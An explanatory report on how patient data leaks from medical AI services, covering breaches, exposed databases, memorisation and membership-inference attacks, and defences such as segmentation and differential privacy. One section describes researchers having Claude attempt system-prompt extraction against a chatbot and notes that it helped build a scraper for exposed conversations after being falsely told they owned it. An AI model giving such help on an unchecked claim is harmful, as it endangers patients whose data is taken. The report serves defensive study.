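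The attempts resembled those from Quad7, a network of hijacked routers. Several China-affiliated groups use these routers to guess passwords, according to *Quad7 Activity*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A firewall has trouble blocking such guesses by IP address because they come from many ordinary routers.

The gang may still get around the second proof by phoning the hospital's help desk, pretending to be the clerk and asking for a reset, or by stealing the token that keeps him signed in. Kutscher describes criminals doing both. Of the intrusions that his company, Google's Mandiant, investigated in 2025, 11% began with voice phishing (tricking people over the phone) and 6% with email phishing. Passkeys help against fake websites because the phone signs a login request only for the real site, but they don't help if the help desk gives the caller a new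 login.

According to Sophos, 97% of ransomware victims whose attack began with compromised credentials had multi-factor authentication in some form. This figure does not measure how often the control works, because a survey of victims leaves out every attack that the second factor stopped, including attempts like the ones Telekom Security saw. "In some form" may also describe an organisation that protects its email but not an old remote-access server, so the figure is a good reason to look for accounts that lack the control. Suppliers often leave such gaps open. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts.

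Once the gang is inside the network as the clerk, it looks for a path from his computer to the records. Network segmentation interrupts this step, which specialists call lateral movement. A second firewall inside the hospital separates the billing office from the chatbot's servers. Only the orchestrator may contact the database, so the clerk's computer can't connect to it.

Inner firewalls need their own complete rules. NIST warns that an administrator may leave out a rule because the outer firewall already blocks that traffic, and a colleague may later change the outer firewall and let the traffic through. Segmentation can also fail when servers are virtual. Hospitals often run many virtual servers on one physical machine, and a firewall outside that machine can't filter traffic that passes directly between them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers who copy whole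 disks from the storage beneath the virtual servers without logging in to any of the servers.

If the gang reaches the orchestrator, perhaps through an unpatched flaw in the web server, least privilege limits what it can take. The database could check each patient's login itself and release only the record of the patient who is logged in at that moment. The gang would then get only the records of people who used the chatbot during the break-in. If the hospital instead gave the orchestrator an account that can read every record, which is convenient for its engineers, the gang could take the records of every patient the hospital has treated. The same limit helps against users who manipulate the chatbot, since the chatbot can't reveal a record it can't fetch.

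Keeping permissions limited takes continual work, because they tend to pile up as engineers add features. Verizon found that third-party organisations took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and permission errors in the cloud, but fixed half of their multi-factor authentication problems within a month.

The gang still has to get the data out, and outbound filtering can block that step. Rule 4 lets the orchestrator contact the model provider, and rule 5 blocks its other connections to the internet, so the gang can't send records from the orchestrator straight to its own server or download more of its tools. But the hospital must leave some routes open. The chatbot has to send replies to patients, so data can leave inside a reply. If the chatbot looks up medical guidelines on outside websites, the hospital has to allow those addresses as well.

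Monitoring is meant to catch intruders who have got past the other controls. Staff or software search the logs for odd behaviour, such as a billing account that opens 4,000 lab results at three in the morning, and then cut off the account to prevent further damage. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim was the first to notice in 52% of cases. In ransomware cases, the victim noticed first in 41% and learned of the attack from the attackers in 44%.

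Staff may have very little time to react to an intrusion. Some gangs specialise in breaking into networks, then pass the access to another gang that steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant reports that the median time between the first gang's entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a hospital leaves a minor malware alert until the morning, a more dangerous gang may already be in its network by then.

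A firewall can detect an attack without stopping it. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 61% of ransomware victims said their firewall had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, but half of those victims still had their data encrypted. Among victims whose firewall missed the attack completely, 71% had their data encrypted. The difference is weak evidence that the warnings helped, because Sophos sells firewalls and relied on victims' own accounts. It may instead reflect better-run organisations having both better firewalls and faster staff.

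### Stolen logins and long stays

Monitoring is hardest when the intruder uses a real account. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) studied 44 threats that had targeted healthcare (25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns). They collected 1,214 records of the techniques these threats used, mainly from MITRE ATT&CK for 2017 to 2024. Twelve of the 44 used valid accounts, meaning genuine logins the attackers had obtained. An intruder with a valid account needs no special tools to get in, and their activity looks like an ordinary user's in the logs.

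The figure of 12 counts threats, not break-ins. One group may have used stolen logins against a single clinic, and another against fifty hospitals. The figure therefore doesn't contradict Verizon's finding that intruders got into 11% of breached healthcare organisations by abusing login details. The 44 threats also include both criminals and state spies, who may choose different methods.

Rahi and colleagues also report that intruders stayed for a mean of 517 days in five campaigns, and argue that a hospital that focuses on blocking entry has no protection against someone already inside. The argument is sound, but the mean is a poor guide to how long criminals stay. The five campaigns lasted 731, 730, 607, 454 and 61 days, and with so few cases, one more short campaign would change the mean substantially.

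All five also involve groups linked to states. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns* describes one as espionage in support of Iranian interests and another as the work of suspected China-based spies. Both had healthcare among their many targets. The other three are less closely connected to hospitals. One is the password guessing through Quad7. Another focused on electric utilities and logistics firms, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Indian Critical Infrastructure Intrusions* (2024). In the third and shortest, the group Volt Typhoon attacked internet service providers, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Versa Director Zero Day Exploitation*.

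The 517 days aren't really the time intruders spent inside one victim's network, either. The 454 days of the Indian campaign cover several victims, from the first sighting in January 2021 to the last in April 2022. Spies who spent one month in each of 15 companies, one after another, would also produce a figure of about 454 days.

Mandiant's figures are a better guide to how long a hospital has to detect an intruder. The median time to detection was 14 days across its 2025 investigations and 122 days in espionage cases. One ransomware intrusion in MITRE's list lasted five days. Intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90. By the time such an organisation finds the intruder, it can no longer tell how they got in or which records they took.

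Rahi and colleagues are also cautious about trends over the decade, because they dated each technique by when MITRE documented the threat, not when attackers first used it. A rise in a technique may mean only that analysts wrote more reports that year.

Their main point about AI doesn't depend on those dates. They compared the techniques in their records with ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and MITRE itself links the use of valid accounts to an ATLAS entry. The comparison doesn't show that criminals have attacked medical AI this way. But a medical chatbot runs on ordinary servers, so an engineer's stolen login gives access to them as it would to any others. An intruder in a hospital database usually causes a data breach, which someone may eventually discover. But an intruder who reaches the system that manages a diagnostic model could make its advice slightly worse,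 and the hospital might never trace a missed diagnosis to a stolen password.

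## Patient data stolen from poorly secured AI services

Some medical AI services have left patients' data where strangers could get it without stealing a password or breaking encryption. *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) describes one such service, an unnamed public chatbot that answered questions from patients and caregivers. Its published description said it stored no chat histories, but the researchers could retrieve its 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in.

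### A chatbot that trusted the browser

The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on eight documents, including patient-education materials and scientific articles. Madrid-García and Rujas began by having an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, test it through a web browser. They falsely told Claude that they had built the chatbot. Claude tried eight ways of getting the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, including asking outright and asking for a poem about the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot generally deflected direct requests.

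Its refusals made no difference, because the system prompt was already in the visitor's browser. With each question, the browser sent the server settings that included the system prompt, the names of the AI models and the rules for searching the documents. Anyone can see this traffic with Chrome's built-in developer tools. The researchers reported only what they could confirm by hand with these tools.

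Part of a web application runs in the visitor's browser, and the rest runs on the company's server. A visitor can read and change anything in the browser part, so developers need to keep secrets on the server and let the server decide who may see what. This chatbot's developers mistakenly treated the browser as part of their own system. TLS couldn't correct the mistake, because the visitor's browser is one end of the encrypted connection. A visitor might also have been able to rewrite the system prompt before the browser sent it back, but Madrid-García and Rujas only read data and did not report trying this.

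The server also failed to protect the conversations. The traffic contained the addresses of other functions on the server, and a file open to any visitor described 25 of them. When the researchers sent requests to some of these addresses, the server answered without checking who was asking. One address returned the conversations, which covered several months and several languages, each with the patient's question, the chatbot's reply and the time.

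The records contained no direct identifiers, but a patient can identify herself by mentioning her town, her job and a rare diagnosis. Some questions probably reached people who weren't looking for them, because the page fetched suggestions from the server as a visitor typed, and the response contained questions that users had submitted earlier.

A stronger guardrail would not have helped. The server fetched these conversations from a database without involving the model, so a chatbot that refused every suspicious question would have leaked just as much. Ordinary controls would have prevented each part of the leak:

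| What a visitor could get | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, model names and search settings | Keeping them on the server |
| Full text of the eight documents | An administrator login that the server checks |
| The 1,000 most recent conversations | The same login, or not storing the conversations |

A login that anyone can create is not enough to protect records, so the server must also check whether each user may see the record they request. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations*, a misconfiguration in Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app, made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user and reach the app's stored data. The researcher who found the problem said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

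Madrid-García and Rujas write that their assessment needed no specialist skills. Anyone can see the settings by opening the browser's developer tools, but retrieving the conversations took a little more skill because it meant sending their own requests to the server. Claude could supply much of that skill. It refused none of their requests, even one for a program to collect all the exposed data, so a criminal with an ordinary subscription might have received the same help.

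The study covers one anonymous chatbot, so it explains how such a leak happens but not how often. It also can't show whether a criminal had already copied the conversations. The researchers told the developers about the flaws in April 2026, and the chatbot went offline for repairs.

Patients could not realistically have discovered that the privacy claim was false. Some may have asked questions they would not have asked if they had known the chatbot stored them. The same description said the system prompt was purpose-built and that AI specialists had validated it, but the prompt in the traffic was short and generic. Madrid-García and Rujas want independent security reviews before launch and periodically afterwards, which could catch both the missing login and the false description.

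### Call recordings stolen from Lena Health

Criminals stole patient data from Lena Health, a small Houston company whose AI "digital helper" talks to patients by phone. The news site DataBreaches.net reported the theft on 28 January 2026, after a group called FulcrumSec advertised the data, most of which came from patients of Houston Methodist, a hospital system. Briefly's *AI "digital helper" Lena Health breach* reproduces part of that report.

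FulcrumSec first said that Lena Health had kept an unencrypted copy of its database in cloud storage open to the internet. The group then gave DataBreaches.net a fuller account, saying it had got in through a major software flaw that became public in early December 2025. A patch was available, but Lena Health had not installed it when the group attacked a week or two later.

Lena Health told the US Department of Health and Human Services that a breach affected the data of up to 3,651 patients, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*. The stolen data included names, medical record numbers and recordings of phone calls about patients' health.

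The hackers' own figures are less reliable. They counted 2,134 patients and 19,542 recordings, but fewer than 7,500 recordings remained after duplicates were removed, according to Rankiteo's *Lena Health and Houston Methodist*, a summary of the DataBreaches.net report that misdates the attack by a year. In a statement that Briefly also reproduces, the hackers described elderly patients discussing incontinence, heart surgery and opioid prescriptions, and said some did not seem to notice they were talking to a machine.

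Faster patching would have closed the route the hackers described. But Lena Health had only a week or two to patch, far less than Verizon's median of 43 days. A hospital could not have prevented this theft by requiring its suppliers to patch at the usual speed.

Lena Health could also have limited the damage by deleting old recordings, or by encrypting the database copy and keeping the key elsewhere. Encryption might still have failed, because the hackers also took staff logins and API keys, which programs use like passwords to reach other services, and the decryption key could have been among them.

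FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.net that it was tired of "AI-driven" start-ups and had "made a point of targeting these snake oil vendors specifically". Extortionists have reason to present themselves as critics of bad security, but a small medical AI company still can't assume that criminals will overlook it.

### Databases without a lock

Serviceaide manages IT support for Catholic Health, a hospital system in Buffalo, New York. In its *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), Serviceaide told patients that a Catholic Health database had been open to the public from 19 September to 5 November 2024. The data may have included Social Security numbers, diagnoses, prescriptions, and email addresses with passwords. The HIPAA Journal reports that 483,126 patients were affected and that the database required no login.

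The database ran on Elasticsearch, a tool for storing and quickly searching large amounts of data. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) explains that anyone can open such a database if it has no password or network restrictions. Either control would probably have protected the data. A firewall that allowed connections only from Serviceaide and Catholic Health would have kept strangers out even without a password.

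Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone copied the data but could not rule it out, so 483,126 is the number of people whose data were exposed, not the number of confirmed theft victims. Complete connection logs might have settled the question. The company learned of the exposure on 15 November 2024 and dated its letter to patients 9 May 2025. A thief who copied the passwords would have had at least six months to try them on other websites before patients were warned.

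The role of AI in this case is doubtful. Lopez reports in *483,000 Catholic Health Patients’ PHI Exposed Due to Unsecured Serviceaide Database* that Serviceaide sells AI agents for IT support, and the AI Incident Database (2025) lists the exposure as an AI incident in *SERVICEAIDE, INC Notice of Data Security Event*. But neither Serviceaide's letter nor its website notice mentions AI. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI systems, although it is good evidence of what a supplier can expose.

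Unimed, a Brazilian network of 340 medical co-operatives and companies with up to 19.7 million customers, exposed patients' conversations with its AI chatbot, "Sara". Researchers at the news site Cybernews found the conversations passing through an open Kafka server, which relays messages between programs. According to TechRadar's *World’s largest healthcare cooperative leaks millions of patient-doctor messages*, the researchers intercepted more than 140,000 messages and estimated from the server's logs that at least 14 million could have passed through it. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, membership card numbers and uploaded documents.

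Unimed disputes much of this. According to thenews.coop's *Unimed medical co-op responds to data leak reports*, Unimed said only three co-operatives used the tool, patients used it for administrative requests and not to talk to doctors, and the system kept no history and couldn't handle the alleged volume. The estimate of 14 million therefore deserves caution.

Unimed's other points are less reassuring, because a server that keeps no history still exposes each message to anyone intercepting it, and an administrative request can reveal an illness if the patient attaches a referral to a cancer clinic. Unimed also said it had no evidence of a leak of sensitive data, although Cybernews reported intercepting confidential medical information. Neither Unimed nor Cybernews reported that criminals had found the server. A login requirement, or a firewall rule that admitted only Unimed's own programs,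 would have stopped the interception.

### Why AI services concentrate the risk

Conversations with an AI can reveal more than ordinary medical records. A doctor's note might record only that a patient's potassium is high. In a chat, the patient might add that she has been skipping her tablets, drinking heavily and hiding both from her husband. Services often store the whole conversation. A thief once had to read through such material to find anything useful, but TechRadar points out that a language model can now sort millions of messages and help write a convincing fraudulent email to each patient.

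The company that stores a chat may not be the one that runs the model. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes Chat & Ask AI as a "wrapper" that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies may protect their own servers well, but their security doesn't protect the copy that the app keeps. A patient who trusts a health app because it uses a well-known model is also relying on the security of the company that runs the app.

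Logs can also help a thief get into accounts. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) describes an unprotected database of 116 gigabytes of live logs from three apps made by Vyro AI, a developer in Pakistan. The logs contained authentication tokens, which may let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step.

Small suppliers add to the risk because each can hold data from many hospitals. *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Xsolis as a healthcare AI company. The company helps hospitals and insurers review patients' care. According to its *Website Notice of Data Security Incident* (Xsolis, 2026), a phishing attack on 20 January 2026 let an intruder take files from its systems. Xsolis noticed two days later.

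The US government's list of breaches records 1,396,519 people affected by the Xsolis breach, many of whom had probably never heard of the company (Ticong, *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports Breach Affecting 1.4M People*, 2026). One client, Legacy Health, told its patients that the stolen information might include diagnoses and treatment dates (Legacy Health, *Notice of Xsolis Phishing Attack*, 2026). Good security at Legacy Health could not have protected the copy that Xsolis held. A passkey might have stopped the intruder if the phishing produced only a password, but not if it tricked an employee into running malware. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, showed on a far larger scale the danger of relying on one supplier.

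An AI service also needs keys for the services it connects, such as a model provider, a phone company, cloud storage and a hospital's records system. If a single program, the orchestrator, holds all of these keys, an intruder who takes it over may be able to enter every connected system.

FulcrumSec's attack on LexisNexis, a legal information company, shows how much such access can expose. LawNext's *LexisNexis Confirms Data Breach* (2026) reports the group's claim that it entered through one unpatched web application in February 2026. That application had permission to read hundreds of database tables and a store of secrets, such as passwords and keys. Wiz's *LexisNexis breach* (2026) lists secrets among the stolen data.

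Least privilege applies to keys too, so a service that only reminds patients of appointments could have a key that opens the calendar but not their medical records. After a break-in, the company has to replace every key the intruder could have seen, because a stolen key keeps working even after it patches the original flaw.

### Whether basic failures cause most losses

Missing logins, a late patch and a phishing message caused these leaks, and none required an attack on an AI model. This suggests that basic failures may cause most losses of patient data from AI services. Madrid-García and Rujas reach a similar conclusion about their chatbot, blaming poor software security and data handling more than weak guardrails.

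The known cases are the ones that were easiest to notice. Researchers find open databases because they search the internet for them. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) describes another leak discovered by Cybernews, which exposed conversations from over 400,000 users, and explains that finding it required only knowing how to look for unprotected services. Extortionists like FulcrumSec announce themselves because they want payment. A thief who quietly persuades a chatbot to reveal another patient's record leaves no open server for researchers to find, and the theft may look like an ordinary conversation in the logs.

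This objection is a strong one against the word "most", because the known cases are a poor sample of all losses. The confirmed thefts, at Lena Health and Xsolis, happened through a software flaw and a phishing attack, while nobody has shown that criminals copied anything from the open systems at Serviceaide or Unimed. Criminals do steal from open storage, however. ThaiCERT's *KillSec Ransomware Attacks MedicSolution, Compromises Healthcare Data in Brazil* (2025) describes a gang that took more than 34 gigabytes of lab results, X-rays and other files from a healthcare software company whose storage had been open for months. That company's service was not an AI system, but a search for open storage would find an AI company's as well.

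The objection doesn't weaken the narrower claim that basic security failures are enough to cause very large losses. Such failures aren't new. In 2020 a security consultant found the data of more than 2.5 million patients in two folders that Cense AI hosted without passwords (The HIPAA Journal's *AI Company Exposed 2.5 Million Patient Records Over the Internet*).

Mandatory reporting reduces the bias somewhat, because suppliers to US hospitals have to disclose large breaches even if no journalist finds them, but they can report only the breaches they detect. A better method would be to choose a set of medical AI services in advance and test all of them for both ordinary flaws and manipulation through the chat. Oversecured's *Security researchers find vulnerabilities in mental health apps* describes a partial version, in which a security company tested a group of apps with tens of millions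 of downloads in total. Some had been through several randomised clinical trials, which test whether an app helps patients, not whether it keeps their messages secure. Even a systematic test can't show how many of the flaws it finds have been used by criminals.

A hospital choosing a supplier should still look at the basic controls first, because an attacker who can download every conversation from an open database doesn't need to manipulate the chatbot. But the hospital shouldn't treat a supplier's lack of reported breaches as evidence that its chatbot would resist manipulation.

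## Patient data revealed by the model's own answers

A model can disclose patient data even if nobody breaks into a database. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that buys an AI system to suggest text for patient summaries. The developer trained the system on old notes that still contained names. A doctor starts typing a line about a cardiology follow-up and accepts the suggested ending, which puts another patient's name into the chart.

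A language model's answers can reveal patient data because of how the model is trained. The model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program has the model predict the next word of a text, then adjusts the weights to make the real next word more likely. The weights mostly capture general patterns, such as the link between lisinopril and high blood pressure, but they can also enable the model to reproduce a particular patient's note.

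Only data used in training can leak this way. An assistant that fetches a patient's record when she asks a question may still reveal the record by other routes, even if its developer never trains on it.

### Four ways to learn from a model

| Name | What happens | Access needed | What a criminal could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model repeats text or medical codes from its training data | Permission to send prompts, and often the start of the original record | Names, dates, diagnoses |
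| Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data | All or part of that record, and usually the model's confidence scores | Knowledge that the person was, say, a cancer patient |
| Model inversion | An attacker works backwards from the model's output to a likely attribute | Some facts about the person, and the model's outputs | A probable diagnosis or gene variant |
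| Model extraction | An attacker trains a copy of the model on its answers | Many queries | A product to sell, or a private copy on which to rehearse attacks |

To find memorised text, an attacker can have the model generate many passages and compare how predictable each one is to that model and to a second model. A passage that is far more predictable to the target model is probably memorised. According to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, rare and unique text is much more vulnerable than common text, which puts patients with unusual histories at greater risk.

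Model inversion can work on someone whose record was never in the training data. The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, depends on age, weight and certain gene variants. Someone who knows a patient's age, weight and dose can enter each possible variant into a dosing model and see which one produces that dose. This inference relies on general medical knowledge, so removing the patient's record from the training data would not prevent it.

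Model extraction is easy for simple models. A risk score that multiplies ten measurements by fixed weights and adds a constant has eleven unknown numbers, so eleven well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them. Copying a large language model takes far more queries, because the attacker has to train another model to imitate its answers. Extraction directly harms the company that built the model, not the patients.

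### What models repeat from health records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. They gave the models the opening of a record and compared their continuations with the real text. In 10,000 answers, one model reproduced 3,192 identifiers (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations).

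When a medical version of Llama 3 received the first 50 tokens of a record, 4.6% of its answers contained a run of 30 tokens that matched the original exactly. The figure rose to 30.5% with the first 500 tokens. But before the model was trained on any Yale record, 8.8% of its answers to 500-token prompts already contained such a match, so some of the matches must be stock phrases or text copied from the prompt.

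The experiment shows that memorisation happens, but it does not simulate a theft, because Li and colleagues deliberately left the identifiers in the records and a criminal would not normally have the openings of those records. However, they did not try to extract as much as possible, so a skilled attacker might get more. Developers cannot avoid the problem just by training for less time, because memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

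Other models learn from coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and lab results, instead of written notes. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public research collection of de-identified hospital records. They removed sensitive diagnoses from each prompt and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations. When the prompt contained only a patient's age, they flagged nobody. When it contained the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions. Of these flags, 72% were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a condition.

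A model can make a correct prediction about a patient without having memorised the patient's data. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. A more suspicious case was a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else in the prompt, for whom it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Even this is weak evidence of memorisation, because heavy drinking often causes falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend particular care with rare diagnoses and with patients over 85, who made up about 5% of the data and are easier to identify.

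Comparing a model's output for patients in its training data with its output for similar patients outside it helps separate memorisation from medical knowledge. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They took 300 training patients and 300 others, all with depression, and gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the model's continuations of the records for training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also appeared in 11.0% of continuations for training patients with no diagnosis of depression, so a blackmailer would learn almost nothing from the answer.

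Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, also trained a second model on the same records with a random label, A or B, at the end of each. No medical knowledge can predict such a label, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have memorised something. The model's AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, the score for those patients reached 1.000. A model overtrained in this way could also reproduce its patients' records almost perfectly, given enough of the preceding events.

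These results are reassuring about models trained carefully on many patients' records, but less so about a model that a small clinic trains repeatedly on a few hundred. The main model was also tiny by current standards, with 49.5 million weights, and Li and colleagues found that larger models memorise more.

### Finding out whose records a model learned from

Membership inference relies on models' tendency to be, on average, slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data of Llemr, a clinical language model, and 10,000 from outside it. Their basic attack had an AUC of 0.539. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the outside pairs, it correctly flagged only 1.46% of the training pairs. Rewording the questions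 and answers made little difference, so an attacker wouldn't need the exact text.

The amount of patient information in a model's prompt can also affect how much its output reveals. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial records from parts of real ones. The AUC of a membership attack rose from 0.516 to 0.598 as the average share of real information supplied rose from 20% to 50%.

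Even when the average is near 0.5, an attacker may be able to identify a few patients almost every time. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, looked for these patients in seven medical datasets, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. Each record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest, so they could see how much its presence changed a model's confidence. The change was small for most patients, but every dataset had a small group for whom it revealed almost perfectly whether their records had been used in training.

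Larger models exposed many more people. On a set of skin images, attacks on the smallest model did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any image, while attacks on the largest reached at least that level for about one in ten. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers treated each image as a separate patient. It is also fairly small, and attacks on larger models trained on a much bigger set of chest X-rays were less successful.

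Unusual patients were the most exposed, probably because a model has few similar cases to learn from and so depends more on each one. Among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often, and patients with cancer 18% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable images as in the full set, although the models had only learned to judge breast density.

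According to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, the patient's data, and computers running similar models for comparison. Although the attacker already has the patient's data, learning that it was used to train the model can reveal something new. For example, finding a patient's routine blood test in the training data of a model that predicts the success of cancer immunotherapy shows that the patient has cancer, which the test alone doesn't show. In the same statement, Knolle imagines an insurer learning about a customer's past cancer this way and raising her premium.

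An attacker may not need the full record. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when Knolle and colleagues used only basic information, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

The attack can also require little computing power. The team attacked two published chest X-ray models using one ready-made model for comparison, with no training and no graphics chip, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These scores may overstate the attack's success because the training and non-training images came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an X-ray came from.

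### When hospitals share updates instead of records

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Because the records stay at the hospitals, a thief who breaks into the server finds no database of patients.

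A model update depends on the patient records used to compute it. Suppose a simple model multiplies a patient's potassium level by a weight and adds a constant to get a risk score. A hospital trains it on one patient, whose level is 6.1, and the score is off by 0.5. Standard training changes the constant in proportion to the error (0.5) and the weight in proportion to the error times the potassium level (3.05). Anyone who sees both changes can divide the weight's change by the constant's change and get the patient's potassium level, 6.1.

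Recovering patient data is harder when one update combines contributions from many patients. For complex models, attackers search for artificial records that would have produced the same update. The server's operator, or an intruder who has taken over the server, is in the best position to try this. TLS doesn't help because the server decrypts the updates. Hospitals can instead add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the total, so that the server sees only the sum. Knolle and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers can access updates where hospitals deploy a model carefully. But a hospital that joins a project run by an unfamiliar company may not be able to rule out such access.

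Federated learning does not protect the finished model. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who carried out membership inference on models that estimate age from brain scans, including models trained on pooled data and models trained by federated learning. A dishonest participant can also use its updates to corrupt the shared model.

### Limiting the influence of each patient

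Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. The training program caps each record's influence on an update, then adds random noise to hide what remains. The guarantee is:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one record added or removed. M is the training procedure, including its noise. S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that would convince an attacker that a woman's record was in the data. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the record can make any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Knolle and colleagues set δ to one divided by the size of the dataset.

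Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's record helped to train a cancer model. If δ is small enough to ignore, studying the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε:

- With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so the attacker can become at most 73% sure.
- With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the attacker can become up to 99.97% sure.

Differential privacy limits how confident an attacker can become that a patient's record was in the training data. An attacker who starts at 1% confidence can reach at most 2.7% when ε = 1 and 97% when ε = 8. A company that advertises differential privacy with ε = 8 therefore guarantees very little, although real attacks may fall far short of the limit.

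In Knolle and colleagues' tests, stronger privacy settings reduced the risk. However, at ε = 1 the attack on some patients was more successful than the guarantee for a single record allows, because the guarantee covers one record at a time and many patients contribute several. For a patient with eight X-rays, ε = 1 per record adds up to ε = 8 in total, with a larger δ. Applying the limit to each patient solves this, but it requires more noise or a tighter cap on what each patient contributes.

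Researchers disagree about how much privacy protection reduces medical accuracy. In the TUM statement, Georg Kaissis, a senior author of the study, says the changes don't affect the model's calculations. However, the study suggests that some trade-off is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases, though it cites work in which strong privacy reduced accuracy very little. Both findings can hold, because a model's average accuracy may barely change while it gets worse at recognising a condition that only ten patients in the data have. The team's own private models may also lose more accuracy than necessary, since the researchers chose their training settings at ε = 100 and expect separate tuning at each privacy level to improve diagnosis. A hospital should therefore check accuracy for rare conditions separately before it accepts an assurance that privacy protection doesn't reduce accuracy.

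### What the usual controls can reduce

Encrypting the training database does not prevent a model from revealing patient data in its answers. The training program needs readable records, and whatever the model memorises from them is stored in its weights. The company can encrypt the weights in storage, but it has to decrypt them to answer a question. TLS then delivers the answer, including any memorised name, securely to the person who asked. Deleting the database after training doesn't help either, and further training may not erase what the model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that a model kept most of its memorised passages from clinical guidelines after training on a new task.

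Login checks reduce the number of people who can probe a model and help investigators trace those who do. They work best for a model that only a hospital's staff can use, and much less well for a public chatbot, where a criminal can open an account.

Query limits slow attacks that need many questions. At 50 questions a day, one account would need 200 days to send the 10,000 prompts in the Yale experiment. The limits also make model extraction slower and more conspicuous, unless the attacker has many accounts. But a membership attack needs only one query about its target and some comparison queries that look like ordinary use. Hiding the model's confidence scores is a better defence against membership attacks, because those by Nemecek's and Knolle's teams depend on the scores, though other attacks use only the answers.

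Hospitals should remove names and other identifiers from notes before training a model on them, because this limits the harm if the model repeats a note. But de-identification software misses some identifiers. When Li and colleagues checked 200 of their model's outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that the detection tool had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use and family deaths. *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, which applies differential privacy to radiology reports, lists device identifiers and medication names among the details that can remain after de-identification. Removing names also doesn't stop membership inference, because the attacker already has a known person's data and looks for its effect on the model.

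Guardrails can block outputs that look like phone numbers or names. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) regard such filters as a supplement, because the information stays in the model's weights and a persistent user may find a wording that gets past the filter.

### Compared with stealing a database

A thief who wants thousands of names and diagnoses would do better to attack a database than a model, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary breaches are often simpler. Serviceaide's open database exposed nearly half a million patients. The Yale model produced 3,192 identifiers, mostly dates and ages, for researchers who already had the notes. A successful membership attack reveals only whether one person's data was used in training. The attacks on models all come from researchers, and criminals seeking large profits have little reason to copy them while open databases and unpatched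 servers are available.

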